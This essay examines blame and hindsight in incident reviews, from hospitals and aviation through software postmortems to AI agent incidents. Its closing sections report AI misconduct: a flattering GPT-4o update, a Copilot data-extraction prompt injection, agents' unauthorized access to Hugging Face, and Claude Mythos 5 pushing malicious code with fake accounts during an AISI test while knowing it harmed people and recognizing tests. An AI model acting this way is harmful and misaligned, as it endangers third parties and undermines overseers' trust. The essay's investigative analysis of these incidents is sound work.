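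In *Personal accountability in healthcare*, Wachter (2012) describes several ways to decide whether someone deserves blame. David Marx, an engineer and attorney, separates inadvertent errors from shortcuts that people don't see as risky and from conscious disregard of a serious risk, and regards only the last as blameworthy. Allan Frankel and Michael Leonard ask whether the person was knowingly impaired, chose to do something unsafe or has a history of unsafe acts. They also apply a "substitution test" by asking whether others with similar experience and training would probably have made the same mistake in the same circumstances.

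The substitution test resembles local rationality, since an error that most colleagues would also have made was probably caused more by the circumstances than by the individual. The Eastern Air Lines mechanics who left out the O-ring seals would have a good defense, given the eight earlier incidents with the same part. But the people who apply the test usually know the outcome. Caplan's anesthesiologists made a very similar judgment when they assessed whether care was reasonable, and their answers depended on how badly the patient fared. A hospital could make the test fairer by withholding the outcome until colleagues have judged the case.

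Wachter gives an example of what he considers a neurologist's personal failing. A man hit his head playing basketball and developed a severe headache and vertigo. The neurologist, who worked at a distant hospital, twice refused to accept him as a transfer. After another doctor accepted the patient, the neurologist declined to come in overnight to see him, saying that the examination and a normal brain scan made an emergency unlikely. The patient died of a stroke by morning. It would be unfair to blame the neurologist for not suspecting that particular stroke, since doctors noticed the scan's subtle abnormality only in retrospect. But a reviewer could criticize the neurologist for never examining a patient who had been getting worse for days, even if the patient had recovered.

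Wachter and Pronovost (2009), in *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*, propose penalties for clinicians who disregard established safety rules, with hand-washing as their main example. The penalties would range from stern rebukes to fines and suspensions, and would apply only if several conditions were met. The problem must be important and the evidence for the rule strong. Clinicians must have had training and must know what the hospital will hold them to. The hospital must have made the rule easy to follow and dealt with any unexpected side effects, and it must audit compliance fairly and openly.

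This proposal avoids outcome bias better than most accident reviews, because an audit catches a doctor who skips hand-washing whether or not a patient falls ill. It also requires the hospital to fix the conditions first, which is most of what Woods and Cook ask for. In a 2009 blog post, *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules*, Wachter wrote that striking the right balance "will save lives", but his 2012 article has no data on whether discipline makes care safer. It also reports that American hospitals have punished nurses for reckless behavior while sparing doctors, who bring in patients and revenue, so a policy that is fair as written can still be applied most harshly to the staff with the least power.

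Critics also object that the research tradition is unclear about accountability. In 2022 Jean-Christophe Le Coze, a French safety researcher, pointed out ambiguities in what supporters call the "new view" of human error, which treats an error as a symptom of deeper trouble. One important ambiguity is whether the view is a rule for investigators or a claim about responsibility. The cockpit research supports the rule that an investigation shouldn't stop at the error, but it doesn't show that nobody is ever to blame. A thief, for example, acts sensibly given his knowledge and goals but is still to blame. *From Comments on Accountability Sinks*, a blog post that defends a blameless approach to air traffic control, accepts that the approach fails where people have a strong incentive to cheat, as in government procurement.

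### What organizations gain from blame

In their 2010 paper "Those found responsible have been sacked", Cook and Christopher Nemeth argue that "error" remains a popular explanation because it is useful to organizations. Blaming one person keeps managers and the institution from becoming entangled in the accident. It also gives them a sense of control, since they can count errors and campaign against them. It lets other practitioners distance themselves from the accident by assuming that they would have been more careful. Cook and Nemeth add that readers can take a conclusion of "human error" as a sign that the investigation failed.

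A British rail disaster shows the harm such explanations can do. In 1999 a driver passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and two trains collided. Thompsons' *Human error*, an article by a trade union law firm, reports that drivers had passed the same signal eight times in the previous six years, and that the industry had blamed driver error each time. It would be a remarkable coincidence if carelessness alone explained all eight incidents. This evidence about the signal was available before the collision, so criticizing the industry for its response doesn't depend on hindsight.

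Cook and Nemeth offer observations, which don't establish how often organizations assign blame for these reasons. Some blame is correct, and an organization can benefit from a true finding as well as from a false one. Blaming "the system" can be convenient too, because a manager who ignored a specific warning may then escape notice.

### Do second stories escape the bias?

Investigators also write second stories after the accident, when they know the outcome. The investigators at Dryden singled out the broken power unit, the overruled captain and the regulator's staff cuts because these led toward the crash. The same airline may have made similar compromises on many flights that landed safely. Like the captain, the managers who sent the plane out with a broken power unit couldn't foresee the weather and the delays, and had conflicting goals and limited attention, so if local rationality is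 a reason not to judge him hastily, it applies to them too.

Woods and colleagues partly concede this. They write that attributing error to any "person, team, or organization" is a social and psychological process, and that a researcher who traces a disaster to organizational factors is claiming the right to redesign the jobs of hundreds of people. Roese and Vohs report that better stories produce greater hindsight bias, because a coherent explanation makes the outcome seem inevitable. A rich second story may therefore change whom readers blame while making them more certain that someone should have seen the accident coming.

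Second stories still have an advantage when investigators use them to decide what to change. Roese and Vohs point out that hindsight knowledge is appropriate for planning and causes trouble only in judgments about the past. An airline should buy starting equipment for its remote airports if the benefit justifies the cost, whether or not anyone was at fault for not buying it earlier.

To judge the people involved, reviewers need evidence that doesn't depend on the accident. Fitts and Jones had such evidence because they collected errors that pilots had survived and usually corrected. At Dryden, investigators could have counted how often the airline's crews took off in similar weather with a broken power unit, and how often its managers approved such flights. Punishing one captain would have done little to make the next flight safer if most others would also have gone. If most would have refused,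 the airline's pressures alone wouldn't explain the Dryden captain's decision.

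## How software and AI incident reviews use these ideas

Cook's critique reached software through the engineers who keep large websites running. They deal with failures constantly and can reconstruct most of them from logs. In 2009, John Allspaw recommended *How Complex Systems Fail* to them on his blog, Kitchen Soap, and commented on four of its 18 points. He agreed with Cook that naming one cause is dangerous, because a team can come to believe the problem will never return. He still saw some value in asking "why" five times, but later added a note saying he no longer did. He also accepted Cook's point that change introduces new kinds of failure, but objected when operations teams used it as an excuse to refuse changes. He wanted them to work with developers to make each change less risky.

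### Blameless postmortems at Etsy

Allspaw applied these ideas at Etsy, an online marketplace, and described how in a 2012 article for the company's engineering blog. He reposted it on the blog Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. After an outage, Etsy held a blameless postmortem, a review in which the people involved explain what happened without being punished. Engineers whose actions had contributed to the outage gave a detailed account of what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they had expected and assumed, and how they understood the order of events.

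Suppose an engineer deletes live customer records because she thinks she is connected to a test copy. If the reviewers ask what she saw on her screen, they may discover that the live and test windows look identical, and they can change that. A manager who only tells her to be more careful would not find this out.

Allspaw's main argument against punishment is that engineers who expect a reprimand leave out details. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, and latent failures stay hidden until they contribute to another outage. He offers no figures on outages before and after Etsy adopted the practice, so the harm he describes is plausible but unmeasured.

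He denies that the practice frees engineers from accountability. Etsy's engineers were not penalized, but they had to explain what they did, help design the remedies and teach colleagues how to avoid the same mistake, since nobody knew more about it than they did. In his experience, people who feel safe giving details are keen to do this.

Allspaw tells reviewers to look for second stories and copies a comparison of first and second stories from *Behind Human Error*, which Cook co-wrote. He also draws on two other safety researchers, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel. But a company can run blameless reviews without giving up RCA. One reader, who managed software teams, replied that he used a standard RCA template and that once his engineers stopped fearing they would be blamed, they found a couple of key fixes and many smaller ones.

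### The STELLA report

Cook later studied such engineers. In a talk published by IT Revolution, Allspaw describes a year-long project in which Woods, Cook and others examined one incident at each of three companies: Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX. About 20 people met in New York in March 2017 to compare the cases. The report, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, is named after the snowstorm that stranded many of them, and it cites Cook's 1998 essay.

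In all three cases, engineers contained the trouble before it became an outage. In one, a team was setting up a single test server, and a default setting sent an incompatible version of the Apache web server to several hundred machines. The new version wouldn't start, and the site slowed as one machine after another failed. The site stayed up because the automatic updater was broken on a few machines, which kept running the old version. A reviewer who had inspected those machines a day earlier would have listed the broken updaters as a fault to repair.

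In another case, even simple commands took minutes to run on an important server. A program that processed log messages had stalled. Operators' commands were also recorded by a separate tool, partly to provide evidence for later incident reviews, and each command had to wait while that tool tried to write to the blocked log. Cook had warned that safeguards add new ways to fail, and this one slowed down the people handling the incident.

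The companies chose their own cases, and all of them ended well, so the report can't show how often software failures have many contributors. It does give examples of operators creating safety, which Cook had only asserted in his essay. One of its six themes is the difference between blame and sanction, which fits the practice at Etsy, where a review can establish that an engineer's command contributed to an outage without the company penalizing the engineer.

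### One Google Maps error, two analyses

Allspaw and the STELLA group said little about how to analyze the blunt end systematically. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for this called Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST). She treats safety as a matter of control. Managers control teams through policies, teams control software through commands, and both rely on feedback to know whether their control is working. The analyst diagrams this structure, then asks what each controller did or failed to do, what they believed at the time, and why that belief seemed reasonable. The last two questions are close to the idea of local rationality.

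In the talk *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, Google reliability engineer Barroso (2026) compared the method with root-cause analysis on a Google incident. Google Maps had imported city names from a US Census dataset and started showing labels such as "Indianapolis city (balance)". The dataset had passed Google's evaluation, and the company learned of the problem from users. Staff corrected some names by hand while engineers restored the old data, and the two sets of fixes conflicted.

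| | Original RCA | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Why the bad data got through | The evaluation tool couldn't detect wrong city names; the import policy didn't say which states to check | The import team thought its policy would catch any problem, because faults in earlier datasets had been spread evenly |
| The response | Restoring the old data quickly "went well" | Engineers were slow to restore it; they thought it unnecessary, and it was unclear whose job it was |
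| Wider conditions | None listed | Datasets had outgrown the evaluation process, the tool and the incident response |

The import team's belief mattered because only six states had errors. Reviewers who checked five of the 50 states at random would have missed all six about 51 percent of the time, and those who checked ten would have missed them 24 percent of the time. A small sample is enough when every state has the same faults, as the team had reason to expect. The team had never imported a Census dataset containing city information. The RCA's verdict on the response, which appears in an earlier version of the talk by Barroso (2025), also shows how reviewers can miss something by treating part of the story as a success.

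Barroso concludes that CAST taught Google much more than the RCA did, and the comparison supports him on this incident. But he is an advocate of the method, the CAST analysts already had the RCA to work from, and he gives no data on whether similar errors became rarer. He also describes RCA as purely technical, which is unfair because this one blamed no individual, found two root causes and traced one to a policy. The RCA's remedies included an automatic block on large datasets with naming errors, which is stronger than most remedies proposed in the New York hospital's reviews.

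Neither version of the slides cites Cook, but in the abstract Barroso contrasts "sharp-end mitigations" with "blunt-end systemic factors", the terms Cook and Woods used. He also lists reasons why analysts stop at a particular event, including that it is familiar, that someone can do something about it and that it is politically acceptable. His list is close to the one Woods and colleagues gave in 1994.

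### Three kinds of factor in AI incidents

Incidents involving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers, raise a new difficulty, because the operator at the sharp end may be a piece of software. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort what can contribute to such an incident into three groups:

- System factors are features that the agent carries into every task, such as its training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions and the code that connects it to its tools.
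- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with more access than the task needs or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out.

Cognitive errors come closest to the harm, but Ezell and colleagues think they arise from the other two groups. Woods and Cook similarly treat human error as a symptom. Ezell and colleagues cite Leveson but neither Woods nor Cook, draw on methods from aviation and nuclear safety, and use the term "root cause" freely.

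In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o excessively flattering, an incident that fits Cook's argument about joint causes especially well. OpenAI wrote that several changes to the model's training "had looked beneficial individually" but might have caused the problem in combination. If that is right, a reviewer who examined each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

Investigators often can't apply the framework because they lack the records. Ezell and colleagues tried it on a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a malicious email extract private data. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to identify the email's instructions as untrustworthy or had identified them as untrustworthy and followed them anyway. They want developers to keep logs of everything the agent received and did, along with its written reasoning,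 and to give investigators access when an incident is serious enough. Hindsight can't change these logs the way it can change a witness's memory, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behavior.

### The search for a decisive error

Other AI researchers look for the single root cause that Cook says doesn't exist. In "Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?" (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues studied systems in which several agents work on a task together. They call an agent's step a decisive error if acting correctly at that step would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, they choose the earliest. They hold the agent that took that step responsible for the failure.

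They collected failure logs from 127 such systems, had people mark the responsible agent and the decisive step, and tested whether language models could find them. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best for naming the step only 14.2 percent. Later in 2025, Alva West and colleagues, in "Abduct, Act, Predict", had a model predict what would have happened if a step had been corrected. They reported finding the right step in about 47 percent of logs from automatically built systems and 29 percent from hand-built ones. In "AgenTracer" (2025), Guibin Zhang and colleagues corrected steps and reran the task to see whether it succeeded. They used the results to train a small model that outperformed much larger ones.

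The definition would still be a problem with more accurate models. Suppose a planning agent gives a vague instruction at step 3, a browsing agent misreads it at step 7, and a checking agent approves the wrong answer at step 9. If correcting any one of these mistakes would have saved the task, all three were necessary for the failure, and the planner's mistake counts as decisive only because it came first. If instead two unrelated mistakes would each have ruined the answer on their own, correcting just one would not save the task, so neither counts as decisive, although both matter.

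The method also can't find a cause outside the log, such as a developer's decision to leave out a checking agent. An early step whose correction would have made the task succeed is still a good place to start for a programmer who wants to repair a system with little effort. Defenders of root-cause analysis say the same of a root cause. But it is a problem if a company or regulator treats the method's answer as a finding of responsibility.

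### What reporting rules ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for a root-cause analysis of serious incidents. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Ezell and colleagues quote the requirement from the third draft, and the final version of July 2025 kept it. Signatories must report the chain of events, the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including safeguard failures. Despite its name, the analysis doesn't require a company to choose one cause. But it focuses on the model's outputs, and a company could meet the requirement without discussing deadlines, staffing or other decisions at the blunt end.

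*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the forms that authorities and researchers have proposed for reporting AI incidents. The European Commission first asks only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. That gives investigators time, although an early guess may shape what they look for. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lets people filing reports distinguish a direct cause from a contributing factor. But it also offers "human error" as a category, which encourages them to accept error as the explanation, when Cook would have them investigate what led to it.

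Sidhu and colleagues, who cite neither Cook nor Woods, consider the lack of standard rules for monitoring and reporting the most significant gap. They also find no widely used system for collecting near misses. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so an agent's failed attack on a stranger would probably not count. Regulators who hear only about harm will lack the kind of evidence that Fitts and Jones collected from pilots.

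### "Rogue AI" and "human failure"

In 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the dispute that followed, some people called it rogue AI and others called it human failure. Each label is a first story. Calling it rogue AI blames the agent, much as "pilot error" blames the pilot, and leaves out whoever gave the agent its task, its tools and its freedom to act. Calling it human failure blames those people but leaves out why the agent used its freedom as it did. Someone who accepts only the first label will want to retrain the model, while someone who accepts only the second will want tighter containment.

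Commentators were similarly divided over an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that models "went rogue". Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* argued that people can easily set models up to attack, and that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own.

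The figures support parts of both accounts. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organizations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer didn't, and AISI knows of no harm from the attempt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Mythos 5, out of 43 with that model (21 percent). The other models together account for one in 79 (about 1 percent). If AISI tested them under similar conditions, the choice of model made a large difference.

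The test conditions also contributed to the incident. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, without which none could have reached the maintainer, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the institute's admission that its design choices "enabled the behaviour" to some degree. AISI (2026) returned to the incident in October, writing of "contributing causes" and examining its own security as well as the model's conduct, an approach that resembles Cook's.

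Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents to which people and models also both contributed. Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during tests. The test instructions said there was no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. These models had a better excuse than Mythos 5 for treating their targets as simulated, because their testers had told them so.

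Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But the company was examining its own models, and an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents.

### Running the incident again

Investigators can rerun an AI agent with the same instructions and no memory of the first attempt, change one fact, and count how often its behavior changes. A human operator would remember how the shift ended, and other operators, such as pilots in a simulator, would bring different experience to the same situation. Investigators need many reruns, because if an agent attacks 21 percent of the time, ten reruns will contain no attack about one time in ten by chance.

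Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built simulated copies of AISI's test to find out why the model had attacked. In the copies, the model's written reasoning often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the maintainer was part of the simulation, which was the obvious excuse for the attack. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results for models from other companies were similar but weaker.

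In the most informative replay, AISI told Mythos 5 that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and this did not reduce the rate of attacks. If the mistaken belief had been necessary for the attack, correcting it should have made attacks rarer. The result counts against the most charitable version of local rationality, in which the model acted sensibly given false beliefs about its situation. It isn't conclusive, because the model may not have believed what the researchers told it, and the maintainer in the replays really was simulated.

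Mythos 5's answers to the direct questions also support Woods and Cook's warning about relying on knowledge that someone showed outside the accident. The model could state that an attack would do harm and still attack, so its answers did not reliably predict its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

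Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Replays can't resolve this while models can recognize them, and they cover only the agent's part in the incident. The staff who decided to leave internet access on now know what happened, so investigators can't replay that decision and have to study it from records and interviews, as they would any other human decision.
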